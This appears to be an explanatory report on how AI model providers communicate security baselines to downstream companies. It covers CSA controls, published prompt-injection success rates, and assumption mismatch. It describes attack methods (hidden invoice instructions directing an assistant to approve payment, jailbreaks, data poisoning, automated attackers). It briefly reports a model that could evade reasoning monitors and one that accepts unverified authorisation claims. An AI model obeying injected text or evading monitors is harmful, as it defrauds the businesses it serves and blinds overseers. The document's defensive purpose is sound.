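# How AI model providers communicate security baselines to the companies that build on their models

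## The AI supply chain and the idea of a security baseline

A model security baseline is the documented set of minimum security requirements that an AI model's developer commits to meet for that model. Usually, other companies also host the model, connect it to data and tools, or sell products that run on it. Each of them has to decide what to protect in its own part, and it can't do that well without knowing what the developer has already secured.

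IT security has long used baselines. ITU's *Cloud computing*, a collection from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, includes guidance for cloud providers to take baseline security requirements into account when they write their security policies. The duty to pass a baseline along the AI supply chain is newer. One written form of this duty appears in version 1.1 (June 2026) of the *AI Controls Matrix*, a catalogue of security measures first published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body.

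### The parties

The Cloud Security Alliance sorts companies by their role. A model provider trains or fine-tunes a model (fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on narrower data) and distributes it. A platform provider hosts or serves models and often connects them to a business's data and software. The Alliance calls the kind that integrates and governs models for enterprises an "orchestrated service provider". An application provider builds the product that end users see, and the customer uses it. The fifth role, the cloud service provider, supplies the computing infrastructure for all the others. "Downstream" means closer to the customer in this chain, and "upstream" means further from the customer.

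One company can hold several of these roles. A company that trains a model, sells access to it and runs its own chatbot is both a model provider and an application provider. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from a software trade association, gives the example of a security company that develops network-monitoring software and then runs it on its own systems. Under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, a firm that builds its own models and licenses other people's tools has to cover the obligations of both roles, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. It is less clear how to classify an application provider that fine-tunes somebody else's model for its own product. It has done part of a model provider's work, but the Alliance's definition of a model provider also includes distributing the resulting model, which this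 company may never do.

The roles matter for security largely because those in each role know different things. According to BSA, developers know how they made a model but generally lack information about how other companies deploy it. The companies that build it into applications know what they changed, but usually can't directly see the original training or the eventual use. Those who use the finished system know how they use it but little about the training. BSA is arguing for laws that fit each company's duties to its role, and its members have an interest in that conclusion. Its description of the knowledge gaps still seems right, and would hold however duties were divided.

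Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that helps its staff handle claims. The insurer does no training of its own and uses another company's model through a cloud platform, which adds tools for looking up policies and preparing payments, as well as search over the insurer's documents. The insurer is both the application provider and the customer.

### How a model reaches the next company

A model reaches its recipient in one of two main ways. In the first, the model stays on servers run by the model provider or a platform provider, and the recipient sends it text through a hosted interface and gets text back. The recipient sees the outputs, the documentation and whatever settings the host exposes. It can write standing instructions for the model, choose which documents and tools to connect, and sometimes order fine-tuning as a service. It can't inspect the model's parameters or the filters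 around them, and it may not notice when the host changes either. The host can log traffic, block an abusive user, or fix a weakness for everyone at once.

In the second, the recipient downloads the weights, the file of numbers that training produced, and runs the model on machines it chooses. It can see and change every parameter, so it can fine-tune the model, compress it, or train away the refusals that the provider put in. It also takes over the work that a host would have done, such as filtering, monitoring and controlling access. The provider can publish a corrected version, but it cannot repair or recall copies already downloaded.

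However, full access to a model's weights does not include access to its training data, and a company that downloads the weights may be unable to tell from them whether someone secretly added bad examples to that data. On this point, it depends on the provider's word about as much as a company using a hosted interface does.

BSA makes a related distinction between a model and an AI system, which is the complete product with its interface, safeguards and connections to other software. It compares them to an engine and a car. Weights are only the model. A hosted interface normally includes some of the rest of the system, though the recipient can't always see how much. A provider that runs the service can therefore make commitments about how it operates. A provider that only releases weights can make commitments about how it produced the file and the file's condition on release, but after that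 it can only give advice.

A platform provider may serve a closed model by agreement with the company that trained it, or it may download and serve an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify). The two look nearly the same to the insurer, because it uses both through an interface on a cloud platform. But with the open-weight model, the model provider has no part in running the service, and any filters or logs are the platform provider's.

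### Four kinds of attack

A few attacks account for much of what a baseline must address. The Model Security domain of *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) has 13 controls, and its concerns include prompt injection, model poisoning and the protection of weights.

- **Prompt injection** is an attack in which text the model reads makes it follow the attacker's instructions. In the insurer's case, a repair invoice attached to a claim could contain a line, invisible to a human reader, that tells the assistant to recommend payment.
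- **Jailbreaking** is the use of crafted prompts to get a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse. The person typing is usually the attacker here, whereas in prompt injection that person is often the victim.
- **Data poisoning** means planting material in the training data so that the model learns a flaw. The flaw can stay dormant until a particular phrase sets it off.
- **Tampering with weights** means altering the parameters after training, or swapping the file for a different one, somewhere between the provider and the machine that runs the model. A cryptographic signature on the file lets a recipient detect the change, though it does nothing about a flaw that was there when the provider signed.

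No single party is well placed to defend against all four. Only the company that trains the model can screen the training data. It can also train the model to resist injected instructions, but it doesn't know that this insurer lets strangers attach invoices or that the assistant can prepare a payment. The insurer knows both, but it doesn't know how well the model resists injected instructions unless someone tells it.

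### What counts as a baseline

A security baseline is a set of written requirements that an organisation commits to meet as a minimum. For ordinary cloud applications, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *AIS-02* gives access control, encryption and configuration management as examples of what these requirements cover. An organisation may exceed its baseline, but if it falls short, it breaks a commitment and exposes others who planned around it.

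A control is a single measure, such as signing weight files. The matching entry in a baseline is the provider's commitment that every file it releases is signed. The matrix's own entries are also called "controls", and the one that matters most here requires a company to have a baseline. A target is a level that a provider is working towards and may miss, such as halving the success rate of prompt injection by the next release.

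A test result, such as 3 of 100 injection attempts succeeding, measures one version of a model under stated conditions. It does not commit the provider to anything about the next version. It becomes part of the baseline only if the provider uses it to set a minimum standard, for example by promising not to release any version on which more than 5 of the same 100 attempts succeed.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) mostly covers baselines, metrics and tests under separate headings. Control AIS-02 covers the baseline. AIS-03 covers metrics, such as robustness against attack, and the acceptable thresholds for each. AIS-05 covers security tests, with acceptance criteria that automatically block a model that fails them. The AIS-03 guidance also uses the word "baselines", but there it means acceptable levels of performance against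 which a company can spot deviations. Because metrics and thresholds come under a separate control, a model provider could write a baseline that fits the AIS-02 guidance but contains no numbers.

### Control AIS-02

Version 1.1 of the matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Bregkou, and includes all of the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. AIS-02, "Application Security Baseline Requirements", comes from that older matrix. Its wording reflects that origin, is the same for every role, and mentions neither AI nor any other company: "Establish, document and maintain baseline requirements for securing applications." The control's supply chain content is all in the implementation guidelines that the Alliance published for each role on 22 June 2026.

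Some of the advice applies to everyone, and the rest differs by role. All parties are to define AI-specific requirements, keep them in a central repository with version control, align them with recognised standards, review them regularly, and communicate them to "relevant stakeholders".

The Cloud Security Alliance wants the model provider to set a security baseline that covers model development, from data collection and preprocessing to training, validation and testing. The baseline should set requirements for data security, including access controls, integrity checks and privacy techniques such as anonymisation, and for secure design, including robustness against attack and the reduction of bias. The provider should keep the baseline up to date as a reference for its development teams and to help auditors. It should also communicate the baseline to the platform provider and the application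 provider "to ensure downstream alignment".

The platform provider's baseline covers how the platform is operated. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) list secure provisioning, configuration management, monitoring, logging and incident response. For interfaces, they add authentication, authorisation, input validation and rate limits. The platform provider is supposed to document these measures as its "minimum acceptable security posture", keep them aligned with the model provider's baseline, and work with the companies on either side of it to keep the baseline consistent across the supply chain.

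Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the application provider sets requirements for user authentication, authorisation, data protection, input checking, output encoding, secure coding and testing, and keeps them aligned with the upstream baselines of both the model provider and the platform provider. It then communicates the resulting baseline to the customer, with guidance on how to verify compliance. The Alliance asks for verification guidance only at this last handover, and does not ask the model provider to supply any.

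According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), customers should set their own criteria for judging providers, regularly assess AI products against those criteria, and work with the providers on any gaps.

This is a sensible outline of who should talk to whom, but under AIS-02 the Alliance doesn't specify what the model provider's message should contain, what form it should take, or how soon it should follow a change. The baseline it describes is largely a document for the provider's own developers about how they handle data and design models. An insurer could read it and still not learn how the finished model behaves when an invoice contains hidden instructions. The guidance for model providers also doesn't distinguish between hosted models and downloadable weights, although a provider that posts weights on a public site often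 doesn't know who its recipients are and can do little more than publish the information.

"Alignment" is also undefined. It could mean at least two things: that nothing in the downstream baseline contradicts the upstream one, or that the downstream party makes up for whatever the upstream party leaves out. A downstream party can often meet the first definition by doing nothing. Meeting the second takes work and is presumably the purpose of alignment, but it requires knowing what the upstream party has left out.

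It is just as unclear who checks that alignment was achieved. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidelines for auditors. Under AIS-02, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists six checks, including that a formal baseline exists for each model type, that deployed systems apply it, and that the provider reviews it after significant updates. None of the six covers whether the provider told anyone downstream about the baseline. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) has eight checks, but none compares the service provider's baseline with the model provider's. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) has five, none of which involves a comparison with the upstream baselines or a review of what the customer received.

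The exception is at the end of the supply chain, where the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) has the auditor compare the customer's baseline with the one its provider recommends. That provider will often be the company that sold the application, in which case still no one checks the handover from model provider to platform provider.

An auditor could look anyway, since the Alliance tells auditors to apply professional judgement and adapt their procedures. Related controls in the matrix cover how the parties divide responsibility, and one calls for a Model Security Manifest, a security record for the model. For the platform provider, the Alliance has auditors check under a separate control on deployment that upgrades don't introduce "mismatched security postures", and under another that contracts pass upstream obligations downstream. The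 matrix binds only companies that choose to adopt it. Bregkou describes two levels of public assurance for those that do: a self-assessment using a 320-question questionnaire, and certification after a third-party audit.

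## What a model security baseline should tell its recipients

The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't specify what the model provider's message should contain, so it makes sense to start from the decisions the recipients have to make. The insurer must decide whether strangers' invoices can go to its assistant unfiltered, whether the assistant may prepare a payment without a person's approval, and which customer details it can send to the model. It can't make these decisions from a list of the provider's good security practices.

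### Four kinds of statement

A model provider can make four kinds of statement about security to the companies downstream:

- Practices are what the provider does, such as restricting who can change the training data.
- Measurements are what it found when it tested the model, such as how often injected instructions worked.
- Expectations are what it counts on recipients to do, such as having a person approve every payment.
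- Exclusions are what it doesn't protect against, such as instructions hidden in scanned images.

Practices, measurements, expectations and exclusions go wrong in different ways. If a provider misstates a practice, it has broken a commitment. An honestly reported measurement can still go out of date because the provider changes the model or attackers get better. If the insurer ignores an expectation, it is responsible for the resulting gap. An exclusion leaves a risk with the insurer from the start, and the insurer has to cover the gap, avoid that use of the model, or accept the occasional loss.

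The Alliance's AIS-02 list for model providers mostly covers practices. It mentions robustness against attack only as a design requirement, which a provider could meet by writing that it trains its models to be robust. The list does not require any measurements, expectations or exclusions.

Elsewhere, the Cloud Security Alliance does ask for measurements. Its AIS-03 guidance asks all parties to share regular reports on security metrics, and its AIS-05 guidance asks them to share test results and incident information promptly. A provider that followed this guidance would send some measurements to the companies that build on its models, though the Alliance doesn't specify which ones. The AIS-04 guidance asks providers to share information about how they develop their software only "to the extent compatible with their disclosure policies", which providers write themselves.

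Test results would affect what the insurer lets the assistant do. If the assistant follows instructions hidden in an invoice one time in ten, the insurer probably shouldn't let it read strangers' invoices and prepare payments in the same session. If the rate is one in ten thousand, requiring a person to approve large payments might be enough. The Cloud Security Alliance holds application providers accountable for controls in the products they offer, so they can't answer a customer's complaint by pointing to the model provider's training methods.

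The recipient also needs to know which jobs the provider has left to it. Google's list of controls for its Secure AI Framework shows who can implement each one. Both the companies that create models and those that use them can do adversarial training and testing, which means exposing a model to attacks to find and reduce its weaknesses. Only the companies that use models can manage who has access to an application. A model provider that relies on access management therefore has to say so, because those companies are unlikely to meet an expectation they haven't been told about.

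### The contents and the decisions they inform

A baseline should state the exact model version so that recipients know which test results apply and when to repeat their own tests. The product name is often not enough. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the models' tests, safeguards and known limits, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. If a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as touching on certain cybersecurity or biology topics, the service can have an older model answer instead. The version statement for a hosted model therefore has to cover the weights, the safeguards and any model that may answer in its place.

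FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, advises companies to pin model versions, which means using one named version until they choose to switch. That way, a provider's changes don't reach them unnoticed. Pinning only helps if the provider says what stays the same within a version. In its guidance on AI governance, FINOS warns that any upstream change can affect the reliability of downstream systems, whether or not the provider gives it a version number.

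**Integrity of the weights.** For a downloaded model, the provider should publish a signature for each file and say where to find the key that verifies it, so the recipient can check the file before loading it. A company that uses a hosted interface can't check the files itself, so it needs the host to state that it verified the signatures and didn't alter the model afterwards, for instance by compressing it. Alterations can change how a model behaves under attack, so the provider should also identify the exact file it tested.

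**Safeguards inside and outside the model.** Some protections are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to ignore instructions found in a document. Others are separate software that the service runs around the model, and even a company that buys access through a platform may not get all of that software.

Anthropic describes two pieces of such software. Its prompt injection probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic runs the probes in many of its own products, but an insurer that builds its own assistant on the same model couldn't infer that it gets them too. It would have to ask to find out whether it needs to build or buy a filter.

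**Data retention.** Claims files contain medical reports, bank details and photographs of people's homes. Before the insurer sends these to a hosted model, it needs to know how long the host keeps prompts and answers, who can read them, whether the provider trains on them, and whether text flagged by a safety filter is kept longer. It can then decide whether to remove personal details first, and what it can promise its own customers about deletion. A host that deletes everything immediately can't help reconstruct an attack a month later, so the insurer may want its own logs. FINOS says companies should set retention and deletion terms in their contracts with model providers. If the model runs from downloaded weights, these questions are for whoever runs the machines, because the model provider never receives the data.

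Descriptions of known weaknesses are most useful when they are specific. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. The insurer's assistant will read emails saying that a manager has already approved a payment, so the insurer should check approvals in its claims database rather than rely on the model's judgement.

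OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that models like Astra, which has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, could evade monitors that read this reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade such monitors. Still, a company that plans to catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning would do well to check the model's actions too.

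A provider should also separate the weaknesses it found from the things it never tested. The insurer can then run the missing tests itself and design around the confirmed weaknesses without retesting them.

A baseline should tell recipients which settings they need. OpenAI, for example, has a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions telling an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) when to stop and get the user's approval. In deliberately difficult simulations of office work, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. An insurer whose assistant prepares payments should therefore want this setting, but should find other protection against leaks. OpenAI calls the policy the default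 for users, so a company that writes its own instructions for an agent should check whether it has to add the policy itself.

Default settings can mislead even specialists. Gray Swan, a firm that tests model security, found that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking, a stage in which the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic explains that a change in its interface had turned thinking on whenever a user left the setting blank. In tests where the model operated a computer screen without injection probes, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without. A baseline should therefore state both the recommended value of a setting and what happens if the recipient leaves it unset.

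**Tested attacks.** The provider should list the attacks it tried, where it tried them and how often they worked. The recipient uses this list to decide what to test itself and how much the application may do without human approval. If the provider tested injections in web pages and code but not in scanned invoices, the insurer has to test those itself.

### Prompt injection results from two developers

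An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which an attack works under stated conditions. Anthropic published such rates for prompt injection on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI did so on 3 September. Both have since released newer models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), but the September results still illustrate well what a recipient gets and how hard it is to use.

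Both companies used a benchmark, or standard set of tests, from Gray Swan. The firm runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. It then selects attacks that work across several models and replays them against new ones. The attacks try to make a model steal private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

Both also used automated attackers. Shade, a Gray Swan tool, learns from its failures. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the new models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. OpenAI used its own attacker, GPT-Red. It reports a "defender success rate" of 99.79% against GPT-Red's indirect injections, which are hidden in third-party material, so 0.21% of them worked.

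| Model and setting | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: coding, tools, computer use | 1,804 recorded Gray Swan attacks | 1, 10 and 15 | General filters on, injection probes off | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra: coding, tools, computer use | 1,810 recorded Gray Swan attacks | 15 | On, type unspecified | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra: indirect injection | GPT-Red | Average per query | Unspecified | 0.21% |
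| Fable 5.1: coding | Shade, older version | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Probes off; on | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios; 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1: coding | Shade, stronger version | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Probes off; on | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios; 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1: computer use | Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Probes off; on | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios, both times |
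| Fable 5.1: browser | Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Probes off; probes and action classifier on | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios; none |

The first two rows report 1.0% and 8.5% after 15 attempts on the same firm's benchmark, but the two sets of attacks weren't quite identical. Anthropic switched off its injection probes but kept its general filters, which passed 23% of the runs to older models. OpenAI tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" without specifying the safeguards. The gap is wide enough that Fable 5.1 probably resists these attacks better, but the results don't establish that it is eight times as safe.

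A score can also change while the model stays the same. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, attacks on it had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September, Anthropic gave a rate of 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. In between, it added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began counting answers from fallback models. A customer comparing the two figures might think Opus 5 had got worse.

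The automated attackers are even harder to compare. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so a low rate partly shows that the training worked against that particular attacker. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it mentions no such split for prompt injection. Shade has a different advantage because it practises on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, because real attackers risk detection with each attempt and usually don't know the system they are attacking.

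Results also depend on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported that the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical screen. But in the Shade tests, the later Fable 5.1 was far more vulnerable when coding than when using a computer. An insurer whose assistant reads invoices and calls a payments tool can't safely use either the coding or the computer-use figure to estimate its own risk.

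In the Fable 5.1 coding tests with the older Shade, a filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking flagged 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and these went to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. Attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time, close to the 7.03% that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.8's own coding tests. So the published figure for Fable 5.1 mostly measured Opus 4.8, and the filter had increased exposure to these attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Anthropic found practically the same attack success rate with and without the fallback.

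Fable 5.1 answered 369 of the requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. That is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. When none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With the stronger Shade, none of 2,826 direct requests led to a successful attack, which lowers the limit to about 0.1%. These were also requests that the filter had let through, and they may have contained milder attacks than the ones it caught.

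The zero in the browser test needs the same care because Anthropic got it inside its own product, Claude Cowork, with both the probes and the action classifier running. The 2.64% figure is for a configuration without safeguards, which Cowork users never have because Cowork always runs the probes. But that higher figure may well be the closer guide for a company that builds its own browser agent and doesn't get the probes.

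### Repeated attempts

An attack that succeeds only 1% of the time is likely to succeed at least once if the attacker can repeat it enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for ten attempts, about 63% for 100, and over 99% for 500. A fraudster who can attach invoices to claims for free would eventually succeed.

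Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the formula can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan attack success rates for an older model: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% after ten attempts, which is close, and 99% after 100, which is much too high.

The main reason is probably that an average hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose every attack succeeds against one of 100 applications and none succeeds against the rest. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each application, the attacker has broken into only one, not the 63 expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. Fable 5.1's browser results show a milder version of this. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, and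 10 of the 110 scenarios were breached at least once. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the expected number would have been about 26.

This is less reassuring for the insurer than it seems, because the insurer doesn't know whether its assistant resembles the 99 applications or the one. It can find out only by repeating the provider's tests on its own system.

The risk is higher when an attacker can see why an attempt failed and improve the next one, so the hundredth attempt may be far better than the first. A working attack is also easy to spread. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that summarises it. Those thousand attempts nearly all succeed or nearly all fail together, so the formula doesn't apply to them. A host that notices repeated attacks can lower the risk by blocking the sender after the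 third.

Recipients can also easily misread what a rate after many attempts measures. VentureBeat reported that the "breach rate" for Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test had the same number, the rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and a different result in a single scenario would change it by about seven points.

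### What makes a figure usable

A recipient can only use a success rate if it can work out how its own system differs from the one in the test. That means the provider has to say:

- which model version answered, including any fallback;
- whether the attacker replayed old attacks or adapted, and whether it had practised on this model or these scenarios;
- how many scenarios there were, how many attempts the attacker had at each, and what counted as a success;
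- which tools the model had, and whether the hidden instructions were in web pages, code, emails or something else;
- which safeguards were on, and which of these the recipient will get;
- the settings, and the date of the test.

A baseline should report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, because recipients can't work out either from the other. It is better to report rates at several points, such as after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that recipients can see whether repeated attempts help an attacker without relying on the formula. Anthropic supplies most of this for Fable 5.1. OpenAI supplies much of it for the Gray Swan benchmark, but for GPT-Red it tells downstream developers that robustness improved and little about the test conditions.

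Even a complete figure measures how often attacks succeed in the provider's tests, not the probability of a breach in use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's percentages. The provider can't know how often anyone will attack the insurer, but the insurer has some idea of how many invoices one person could submit before a claims handler became suspicious, and of what the assistant could do after a single successful injection. If one person could plausibly send ten invoices, the relevant figure is the success rate after ten attempts.

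The damage a successful attack could do matters at least as much as its probability. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison discussed a test in which about 6,000 injection attempts had failed. By the rule used above, that puts the success rate below about 1 in 2,000, but only for more attempts of the same kind. Willison (2026) agreed that training now makes these attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which one could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. Following that advice, the insurer could let the assistant draft a payment, which a person can cancel, but not release the money.

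## Security assumptions and how they come to differ

A security assumption is something a party takes to be true of another party's component or conduct when it judges its own part secure. For example, an insurer that lets its AI assistant read strangers' invoices may assume, without checking, that the model ignores most instructions hidden in documents, that the platform filters out the rest, and that the policy search never opens the wrong customer's file. An assumption mismatch occurs when one party relies on a protection or condition that the other party does not provide.

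A mismatch can occur even when no single part is faulty. The model may behave exactly as its provider described and the application may be free of bugs, while an attack still works because each company thought the other was screening the invoices. An assumption can also be correct when a company makes it and become false a year later. Companies still have to make some assumptions, because the insurer could avoid them only by training its own model and running its own cloud.

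### Assumptions in software built from parts

The problem is much older than language models. In the early 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build Aesop, a system that generates design tools for software architects, from four existing pieces of software: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two mechanisms for passing messages between programs. All four were written in C or C++, had worked in other projects and came with source code. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years, according to *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995). The resulting system was huge and slow. At first, it took several minutes to save a diagram of about 20 objects.

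The developers of each piece had made assumptions about the rest of the system, and these conflicted. Three pieces had their own event loop, the part of a program that waits for something to happen and decides what runs next, and the loops were incompatible. The database's developers had expected the tools around it to work independently, so the database treated two cooperating tools as a conflict and blocked them. Garlan and colleagues called this "architectural mismatch" and thought one of its worst aspects was that developers never document such assumptions, partly because they lack the vocabulary.

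When Garlan and colleagues returned to the subject in 2009, standards for documenting assumptions existed, but few people used them. Their paper also added new sources of mismatch, including systems that change while they run and misplaced trust between components. Hardening a component against every malicious component it might interact with is expensive and reduces speed, so developers tend to harden it only as far as they think its surroundings require.

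The Aesop team easily noticed its mismatches because the pieces didn't work together, but a security mismatch may have no symptoms until somebody attacks. The insurer's assistant would process legitimate invoices equally well with or without a filter, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal that the filter was missing.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya looked for the same kind of problem in products that contain a trained model. Between November 2019 and July 2020 they interviewed 20 practitioners and asked each for examples of wrong assumptions and their consequences. Two researchers independently judged whether each example counted as a mismatch, and a third helped settle disagreements. They identified 140 mismatches, which they traced to 232 pieces of information that one party had failed to pass to another.

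Of those 232 pieces, 36% concerned the trained model and 16%, the next largest share, concerned the computing environment. Among the pieces about the model, the most common gaps were test cases and data (17%) and specifications (17%), and another 14% were unstated decisions, assumptions and limitations. One software engineer had never managed to get a description of the components, or a reasonable test for them, from the data scientists.

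Lewis and colleagues surveyed 31 practitioners, 15 of whom they had already interviewed. All 16 data scientists rated evaluation metrics as important or very important to share, as did 8 of the 10 software engineers. All 10 engineers gave test cases that rating, as did 14 of the data scientists. The people who build models and the people who integrate them may want somewhat different things from the handover, but the evidence is weak because each difference comes down to two people.

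The study fits the insurer's situation only loosely. The participants were the researchers' own contacts, mostly data scientists, and none of the 34 types of missing information is about attacks. The researchers also counted a failure only if sharing information would have prevented it. Their numbers therefore describe what people fail to tell each other, but can't be used to estimate what share of all failures better communication would prevent.

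### Writing assumptions down

Security evaluators have long relied on stated assumptions. Under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a developer lists its assumptions about the "operational environment", meaning everything around the product. It might assume that users won't write down their passwords, or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true and don't test them. If a buyer's environment doesn't meet them, the product may not be able to provide all its security functions.

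Two rules keep developers from using assumptions to avoid scrutiny. A developer can't assume anything about the product itself, because the evaluators have to examine it. The developer must also state a matching objective for the environment for every assumption, which in effect gives the buyer a list of tasks. For example, if the developer of an operating system states that untrusted networks may reach it only through one file-transfer protocol, the buyer can install a firewall that enforces this restriction.

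Handling third-party components is more awkward for AI. When evaluators can't get the evidence to evaluate such a component, they treat it as part of the environment, with the objective that it works as intended. A company that wanted to evaluate an AI application might well have to treat the model this way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a similar example in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the example, a company called RobotCorp uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software. RobotCorp assures its own configured version but relies on the model as supplied without assuring it.

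That is a reasonable boundary for RobotCorp, which can't inspect how Google trained the model. But a model provider testing its model would reverse the boundary and treat the application as the environment. Each assessment could be correct under its own assumptions and still rely on one that the other company had no plan to meet.

Carmakers' suppliers work under a stricter arrangement. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind (covered in guidance from ISO, 2012). Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the supplier has to assume what it would normally learn from the vehicle's design, such as what the part will connect to. It then develops the part to requirements that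 follow from those assumptions. The company that integrates a chip must verify and fulfil every assumption about its use, according to the chipmaker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*.

If an assumption turns out to be false, Šljivo and colleagues recommend that the integrator redesign the system around the part, modify the part or replace it. They also separate "strong" assumptions, which must hold wherever the part is used, from "weak" ones, which support extra guarantees only in some settings. A model provider could likewise require every recipient to keep strangers from editing the model's standing instructions, but state that its figure for resistance to prompt injection applies only to recipients whose documents are plain text. An insurer that uses scanned invoices would then know that the figure didn't apply to it.

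A general-purpose model resembles an out-of-context part, since its provider releases it without knowing what most recipients will build. A chip supplier can list the voltages and temperatures its chip will tolerate, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) observes that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, whereas people working on frontier AI typically study dangers that don't depend on the application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, arguing that models "cannot be safe in isolation" and that many safety-critical projects should perhaps use something simpler. Handling insurance claims is hardly safety-critical in that sense, but a recipient still has good reason to give the model less to do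 if the provider can't say what its security claims depend on.

### Promises that depend on each other

Computer scientists handle such dependencies formally with assume-guarantee reasoning. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) sets out a version in which a component provides a guarantee as long as its environment satisfies an assumption. The paper's simplest example is a circuit that is guaranteed to give a correct output only if every input is a clear 0 or 1. If an input voltage is halfway between the two, the circuit still meets its specification even if the output is wrong.

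In its simplest form, the provider's promise is "if A, then G" (A → G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. The provider breaks this promise only when A is true and G is false, so if A is false, the provider has kept its promise whether or not G is true. Keeping the promise therefore doesn't make anyone secure unless some other party makes A true.

Now suppose that the model provider and the insurer each make a promise of this kind about hidden instructions in invoices:

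- F means that the application filters out hidden instructions.
- R means that the model resists them.
- S means that hidden instructions never affect a payment.

The model provider promises that payments will be safe if the application filters its inputs, which it expects applications to do. The insurer tells its board that payments will be safe if the model resists attacks, which it expects the model to do. Either safeguard is enough to protect the payments. If both are missing, the payments are unprotected, but neither company has lied or broken its word, because each statement was conditional. The payments are safe in the other three combinations of filtering and resistance, which may help explain how two careful companies end up with neither safeguard.

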